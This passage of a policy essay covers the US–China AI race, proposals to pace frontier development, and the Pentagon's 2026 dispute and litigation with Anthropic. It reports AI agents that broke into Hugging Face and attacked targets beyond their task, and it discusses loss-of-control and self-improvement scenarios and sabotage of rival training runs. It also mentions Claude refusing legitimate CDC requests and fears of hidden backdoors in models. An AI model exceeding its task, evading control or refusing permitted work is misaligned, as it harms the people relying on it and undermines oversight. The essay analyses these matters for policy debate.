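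More competitors increase the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 0.7, the same formula gives 71%. The United States has several leading laboratories that compete with one another, so some of the pressure to cut corners would remain even if China left the race.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. Applying their formulas to the same two-team race gives these chances of disaster:

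| What the teams know | Enmity 0.7 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 29% | 0% |
| Only their own | 61% | 52% |
| Everyone's | 54% | 35% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Teams that don't know their own strength or their rivals' position have neither incentive.

The model is very simple. It assumes that the teams race once, cannot bargain, and all dislike each other equally. Its most useful lesson for the Pentagon's argument is that the risk depends partly on enmity, which governments can change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. An official who tells the public that a Chinese lead would be the end of everything encourages that enmity instead.

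Later models differ on whether fear of disaster can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser alike, so it does not affect how either side compares moving first with moving second. Both then race however large the catastrophe would be. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a more hopeful result with two firms that share one risk of disaster. According to the summary of their work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing can go on for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The results probably differ because the models make different assumptions about whether one side can lower the danger by holding back. Holding back does not help if the rival will cause the same catastrophe a few months later.

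### Whether a lead in AI wins wars

Recent fighting gives some support to the premise of a decisive advantage. The Maven system's part in the operations against Iran suggests that AI can make an air force much faster. But Iran is far weaker than the United States, and the Americans would probably have controlled the air without AI, so the campaign is poor evidence of what a slightly better model would do against China.

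In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in models becomes military domination. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he points out that manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also decide wars, and that people who talk about the AI race rarely explain why a model would outweigh them all. Hegseth's own memorandum lends his argument some support. It lists capital markets and combat data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate" among America's advantages, and the country would keep both if its frontier AI developed more slowly.

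America's lead in AI models is also short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up, Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An army that takes years to change its weapons and tactics may gain little from a six-month lead.

The best reply is that AI has started to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a six-month lead could grow into a capability lead of several years, and the winner might develop weapons or cyberattacks that nobody else could defend against. The first premise could well be true then, but it would be true of the systems that their makers understand least and are most likely to lose control of. Bauschard asks why anybody assumes that the United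 States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all other factors. The more decisive the AI, the larger the chance of disaster that officials should take into account, so they can't use the most powerful imaginable AI to establish the first premise and today's chatbots to establish the fourth.

### What China is racing for

China's published plans strongly emphasise adoption. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, focused on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It set a target of 70% uptake for intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither plan committed the state to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

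Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long said he is pursuing AGI. The Chinese armed forces have also planned for "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. This evidence supports Hegseth's claim that there is a race to put AI into military use. It is weaker evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence and would keep going whatever Washington did. Public plans are a limited guide, because a government would not announce a secret project.

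Chinese officials also express some of the fears that the Pentagon mocks in its posts. In September 2024 a standards committee under China's internet regulator published a safety framework that listed the possibility of AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, though for a one-party state "controllable" also means obedient to the party. These statements count against the assumption that Chinese leaders see no danger, but they don't prove that China would slow down.

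The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation isn't surprising, because in the same essay Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and measures to keep China behind. Governments that reject one deal may still be open to another, and the United States and China agreed that same month to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

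Chinese suspicion is an example of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One country arms to protect itself, and its rival can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when offensive and defensive preparations look the same. AI meets the second condition, because a company can use the same data centre to design medicines or plan cyberattacks. When American officials promise dominance, Chinese planners have to prepare for the possibility that they mean it.

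This makes the second premise partly self-fulfilling. If China hurries because America does, evidence that China is hurrying doesn't show whether it would keep hurrying or stop if America slowed down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the concern that racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, so each learns less about what the other would accept.

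### Whether a bid for dominance invites sabotage

In the worked example, a rival can do nothing worse than hurry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a rival could attack instead. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a leading safety advocate. His co-authors both wanted a strong American military. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts.

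Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that a rival cannot safely let a bid for superintelligence continue. If the bid succeeds, the rival is at the mercy of the winner. If it fails because the developers lose control, everyone is in danger. The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project early, first by spying, then by covertly corrupting training runs, then by attacking power or cooling systems, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They did not want the United States to stop competing, and they also called for domestic chip manufacturing and stronger controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

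If they are right, a public drive for AI dominance could reduce America's chance of achieving it. But the analogy with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens a country with retaliation after it attacks, and a missile launch is hard to miss. A rival would have to sabotage an AI project before any attack, at a point no one has defined. Spies might not notice a software breakthrough until it was too late, or might wrongly conclude that one had happened. The developer could spread its work over many sites, or restart from a stolen or hidden copy of the weights. A strike on American data centres could also start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

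These objections make the standoff look unstable, but they don't make a bid for dominance safe. A rival that doubts it can stop a project later has more reason to act against it early. The Pentagon's argument omits this danger, which belongs among the risks of moving fast.

### The pacing proposals

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had some sympathy for the idea but were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they proposed that governments first decide at what point automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into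 safety work, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also wanted to extend the American lead over China, partly to have more time to manage the risks, and insisted that policy should not put the more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.

Amodei's September proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn more from current models, he wrote, and "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task.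 He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each laboratory gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its staff, systems and training, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

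Amodei shares the first two premises of the Pentagon's argument, at least in part. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes an American slowdown while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance. He wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, partly through chip export controls, so that both sides have more room to negotiate later. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He and the officials disagree about how much time caution loses and how much danger it removes.

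Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the plan. Limits on every American laboratory would protect those already in the lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This does not make the proposal wrong, but his estimate of how much time the country can spare deserves as much scrutiny as Hegseth's claim that it can spare none.

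By December, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also decided not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI for 14 days after training. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Amodei proposed writing a wait of 60 to 90 days into law.

A six-week delay is tolerable when the lead is six to twelve months. Waits of 90 days would be more serious if China did not observe them, because two in a row add up to about six months. Each wait would set companies back by less than its full length, because their engineers could continue the work themselves and with older models in the meantime. Still, a law that required a wait for every new generation of models, and applied only to American companies, could use up a short lead within a few years. The third premise is therefore roughly true of a long one-sided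 delay but close to false for the small steps Anthropic has taken.

Some safety advocates think the steps are far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, so the country could be more cautious. These critics and the Pentagon can't both be right about a fortnight's delay, because a delay too short to make AI safer is also too short to lose the race.

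### What an agreement would have to verify

Amodei's third step has four levels. The lowest is a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. The next two are testing powerful models before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. The lower levels need little trust because neither country would gain much by cheating, but a country that secretly broke the speed limit could gain a great deal.

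The New Indian Express compares the problem with two Cold War agreements. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the arms talks that led to caps on missiles. Satellites can count missile launchers, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre where an AI trains its successor looks like one where it answers users' questions.

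Inspectors would therefore have to find the large data centres, which is fairly easy because they use so much power, and work out what the chips inside them are doing, which is hard. Embedded evaluators could help with the second task inside American companies, but it is difficult to imagine either government letting the other's evaluators work in its best laboratories. Fist and colleagues want public money for verification technology that would let countries check each other without trust. This seems to be the part of the pacing agenda that even an opponent of pacing has reason to support, because the Pentagon would benefit from seeing what Chinese data centres were doing whether or not anyone signed a treaty.

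Detecting violations quickly matters as much as detecting them accurately. Laboratories use their best models privately before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing firms and finds that a longer gap between private and public capability makes breaking a pacing agreement more attractive, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

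This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams are safer when they know less. But that model describes a race without an agreement, where a team uses what it knows about its rivals to decide how much safety to cut. Under an agreement, each side can use the same knowledge to check that the other is complying. If both sides learned from inspections how close the race was and the agreement then collapsed, they could be in more danger than before.

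### Whether the United States could regain a lost lead

Opponents of pacing can accept nearly all of this and still object that a mistake would be permanent. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, American laboratories may never catch up. In the worked example, a permanent defeat scores close to 0, which raises the tolerable chance of disaster towards 30%.

Countries have recovered technological leads before. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and twelve years later the Americans landed on the Moon. Chinese AI laboratories have stayed no more than about a year behind American ones, so the Americans could probably stay that close if they fell behind. Recursive self-improvement would again change the answer, because a leader whose AI improves itself faster every month might pull away for good.

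Anyone who rejects pacing AI development because its failure would be irreversible has to apply the same standard to a disaster caused by speed. A country that falls behind can at least try to catch up, but nobody recovers from extinction, and people who lost control of a superior AI might never regain it.

The New Indian Express finds a deeper problem in Amodei's plan. It draws on a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leading country may pause while the one behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint ends when the follower raises its estimate of the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips does not raise that estimate. On this view, Amodei spends too much of his essay on chips and too little on sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

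Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would throttle China's AI development if Beijing won't agree to a mutual deal. That threat would supply the penalty needed to discourage defection in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that pacing is meant to hold China back.

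An agreement need not risk the whole US lead if China cheats, because the United States could resume development as soon as it caught a violation. If it were six months ahead, it would probably still lead after two months of undetected cheating, but it might not after eight.

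## The argument that a cautious supplier cannot be relied on

Hegseth's January order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release made the armed forces more dependent on the few companies that can build them. Defence officials fear that a company with strong views about the dangers of AI might withdraw its model, or train it to refuse orders, when soldiers need it. The Pentagon cited this fear when it blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic says the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking in public, and federal judges have disagreed about which account is true.

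### From partnership to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model they could use for classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the relationship, most of it undisputed.

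Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these limits when its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

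In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses", which officials also call "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from early December until early March.

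Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. An unnamed defence official told the *Washington Post* that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

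In early January American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether Claude had been used in the raid. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic calls the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access to Claude. Michael said on a podcast that he imagined "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next such raid, with American lives at risk. He went to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised they depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

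Nobody has established what worried the Anthropic employee who raised the matter. Lin noted that the government's files do not show whether the employee doubted Claude could do the job or thought the raid was wrong or illegal. Both sides agree that before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and did not suggest that its models were unsafe. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.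 On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in the post that mocked effective altruism.

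OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman later said that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The part of the contract that OpenAI published relies on existing laws and policies to prevent surveillance and autonomous killing. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out that this gives OpenAI no separate right to forbid a lawful use. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over concerns about surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation. The Pentagon also brought in xAI for classified work. Michael said he wanted every laboratory on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

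Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran while it looked for replacements. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had taken Claude out of the Maven system.

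### The case for distrust

A commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will work. If a unit relies on AI to find targets and the AI stops halfway through a raid, people may die. An AI developer decides through training which requests its model will refuse, and releases a new model every few months, whereas an ordinary weapon does not depend on its maker's opinions once the army owns it.

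Anthropic says openly that it trains its values into Claude. Amodei has written that training on a "constitution", a document of moral principles, gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Judge Gregory Katsas quoted him on this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September decision in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon. Anthropic also told Lin that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it then risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep those limits. Many people would admire this, but a general could conclude that neither money nor pressure will change the company's mind if it comes to object to a war.

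Michael's second argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make the law that governs the armed forces. If each supplier could add its own rules, the Pentagon would have to check its war plans against several companies' terms of service, and unelected company directors would have a say in defence policy. Thayer (2026) made this argument calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a vendor that supplies something vital to a mission and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

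A supplier's beliefs can therefore be a security risk even when they are sincere and decent, so critics don't have to show that Anthropic wishes the United States harm. Michael weakened his case by claiming more than he needed to in a four-page memo of 2 March, where he called Anthropic "a hostile party" that might hide backdoors in its software or disable Claude in the middle of a battle.

### Whether Anthropic could stop an operation

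Lin found that once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not reach it, change it, shut it down or see what users asked it. An installed model stays as it is until someone replaces it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. These findings rest on sworn statements by Anthropic's own staff, but the Pentagon ran the systems and could have contradicted the statements if they were false. It offered no evidence against them and dropped its claim of backdoor access.

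In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people according to Amnesty International. He added that such use would not have broken either of Anthropic's limits.

The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. Katsas accepted a milder form of this worry. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court also took into account Anthropic's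 theoretical ability to supply updates.

Katsas pointed to occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. Lin discussed one such case from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which has stricter safeguards than the national security version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the CDC did not accuse it of bad faith. The refusals did not involve surveillance or autonomous weapons, so they do not contradict Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), in which the company said that to its knowledge its limits on those two uses had never affected a government mission. Still, the refusals show that trained caution can block legitimate work until the customer complains, and soldiers in a firefight cannot wait for a fix as epidemiologists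 usually can.

The two judges also described the Venezuela episode differently. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation then under way had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform. Lin found only a question from an unnamed executive and a later assurance from Amodei, the company's head. Her version is better documented, but a commander might reasonably remember the question and take little comfort from the assurance, because it did not come from the executive who had raised the doubt.

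Testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before approving it for operations, and they would probably notice if it kept refusing ordinary military requests. They could more easily miss behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden and that appeared only in rare conditions. That danger exists with every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. A company planning sabotage would also have good reason to sign the "all lawful purposes" clause and conceal its plans. The clause protects the Pentagon from suppliers that state their objections openly, which are the easiest suppliers to plan around.

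Anthropic could have declined to supply its next model, but that would have hurt the Pentagon only gradually, because the copies it already had would have kept working while it looked for another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with such a transition. Michael was right that depending on a single supplier was dangerous, but a supplier that went bankrupt or fell behind its competitors would have posed much the same danger. The remedy in each case is a second supplier, and Michael found one within hours of the deadline.

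Lin doubted that the Pentagon ever believed in sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a commander should fear most a tool that is both indispensable and unreliable. The same reasoning explains why the military kept using Claude for months after the designation. It does not explain why Michael was close to signing a contract with a company he had called hostile two days earlier, or why, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model that spring.

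### Limits on use in ordinary contracts

Sellers of software often restrict what customers may do with it. Federal procurement rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the same licences as the public, provided those licences are lawful and meet the government's needs. These rules support both sides, since Anthropic's limits were a familiar kind of licence condition and the Pentagon was entitled to decide that the licence no longer met its needs.

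Arms manufacturers seldom tell an army whom it may shoot, but they do say what their products can safely do. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons as a statement about safety, saying that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone and would endanger soldiers and civilians. If that is right, the limit protects the customer. But when an engineer rates a bridge for 20 tonnes, an army can still inspect it, decide that the engineer was too careful and drive a heavier convoy over it. The Pentagon wanted the same freedom with Claude, and would have kept it if Anthropic had only warned that the model was unreliable instead of banning the use by contract.

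Anthropic's limit on surveillance, unlike its limit on weapons, applies even if the software works perfectly, because the company thinks the use itself is wrong. Michael's complaint about unelected executives is therefore stronger against the surveillance limit.

Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by telephone also hurt the company. Anthropic had apparently meant to be flexible, but Michael cited the offer as proof that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A fixed ban would have given Anthropic less influence over operations, because commanders would have known in advance what they could not do and would have used another tool. If the company can lift a ban on request, the employee who takes the call makes the decision. Anthropic would have been easier to defend if it had offered only fixed limits.

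When suppliers have refused military work before, the Pentagon has usually turned to other suppliers. In 2018 Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon hired other companies and did not declare Google a threat. Seven years later it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil. Google's refusal did less damage than Anthropic's because the military did not yet depend on Google's AI as it later depended on Claude.

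### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon says it has no wish to break the law, so a clause that allows only lawful uses should satisfy everyone. Amodei answered that the law has not kept up with AI. He wrote to Michael that the technology "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways lawmakers had not foreseen.

American agencies, including the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst needs hours to interpret one person's movements, so for a long time the shortage of analysts protected most people more than the law did. An AI model could combine location data with purchase records, photographs and public posts for millions of people at once. The government might buy all of this data legally and still end up with a detailed file on most of the population.

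The rules on autonomous weapons are looser still. The main one, a 2012 Pentagon directive, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or define what level is appropriate, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress. If he did, Claude could be used for a weapon that Pentagon policy had previously forbidden, without any change to the contract.

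The government's lawyers are also the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, officials insisted the programme was legal, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. An "all lawful purposes" clause would have obliged a supplier to go along with such a programme as long as the government's lawyers defended it.

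Michael could reply that the system worked in the end, because a court ruled against the programme and Congress changed the law without any company having to appoint itself guardian of the Constitution. On this view, if surveillance law is out of date, Amodei should persuade Congress to change it. This is a good reply to a company that wants to decide what the government may do, but a weaker one to a company that only wants to decide what it will sell. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything lawful, because OpenAI and xAI were willing to take its place. The refusal would have amounted to a veto only if Anthropic had been the sole source of a technology the country could not do without, and by March it was no longer the sole source.

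Democratic control also limits the Pentagon. Congress decides when a defence secretary may exclude a supplier, and the lawsuits over Anthropic were largely about whether Hegseth had exceeded the powers Congress gave him.

### Where the two limits come from

Hegseth blamed effective altruism for Anthropic's refusal. But in its statement of 27 February, the company said it refused because today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and because mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights. It did not mention extinction, future generations or a loss of control over AI in giving these reasons.

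Many people who hold the same views have no connection with the movement. In their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaign for privacy, stressed the importance of Anthropic's advocacy for guardrails. Others who filed briefs for Anthropic included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, a taxpayers' group and employees of OpenAI and Google. In October, Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). This support shows that people can reach Anthropic's position for different reasons, although some of these supporters cared more about the limits of government power than about AI and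 may not have insisted on the same guardrails.

Concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have some links with concern about catastrophic risk. In January Amodei published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and asking democracies to forbid certain uses of AI. Longtermists count a permanent dictatorship among the worst things that could happen, and cheap mass surveillance would make one easier to maintain. Doubts about autonomous weapons are partly doubts about alignment, since a weapon that attacks the wrong people is not doing what its users intend. Someone who has spent years thinking about AI escaping control will probably notice such problems sooner.

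Yet concern for civil liberties and ordinary engineering caution explain the choice of these two limits better than fear of catastrophe, which would not by itself lead a company to choose them. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, which could do far more harm than one autonomous drone. Claude's restrictions on helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons reflect fear of catastrophe most clearly, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was not about those.

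The Pentagon's supporters sometimes overlook this distinction. In November, the America First Policy Institute urged the appeals court not to reconsider its ruling, pointing to Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Such statements may show how seriously Anthropic takes its principles, but they are poor evidence that it would disable a weapon. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the same statement on extinction in 2023, and Musk has warned of AI catastrophe for years. If fear of AI makes a supplier unreliable, the companies the Pentagon chose to replace Anthropic are unreliable too.

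### Lin's injunction and the April refusal

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress lets a supplier challenge an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged everything else in a California district court, including Hegseth's use of an older supply-chain law, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with the company.

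On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from carrying out these measures during the case. She thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for public criticism. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

The appeals court was less sympathetic to Anthropic. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio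 station. That was an overstatement, because the judges had decided who should bear the risk of harm while the case continued and had not yet ruled on whether the designation was legal. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair and agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

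### Two final rulings on the same facts

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two courts interpreted different definitions of a supply-chain risk. Lin considered the older law, which defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system. Congress wrote that definition in 2010 with attacks on the Pentagon's networks in mind. Lin concluded that an American company which openly negotiates over its terms is not an adversary, and that the government had no evidence the company would become a saboteur.

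In the 2018 Act, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Anthropic argued that Congress still had people with bad motives in mind, because it used "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling this manipulation not just a risk but a "certainty". He saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but thought its intentions irrelevant.

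Lawyers disagree about this reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, complains that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority can answer that Congress used "adversary" in 2010 and must have had a reason for choosing a wider term in 2018. But the wider reading creates a problem, because all the leading laboratories train their models to refuse some requests and so, on Katsas's definition, manipulate their products. They are still protected, because the secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do.

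Lin found nothing in the government's files to show that Hegseth had considered a milder measure, such as hiring a second supplier or keeping Claude out of weapons systems. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had adequately shown that no milder option would work. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

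The judges also differed over Anthropic's right to a hearing. Lin held that the government should have let the company respond before acting, and that no urgency justified skipping this step. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it object afterwards. The court excused the failure to follow the Act's normal procedure as an error that made no difference to the result, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

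The two courts disagreed most sharply about free speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had harmed the company, but they differed over whether the advocacy had caused the harm. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

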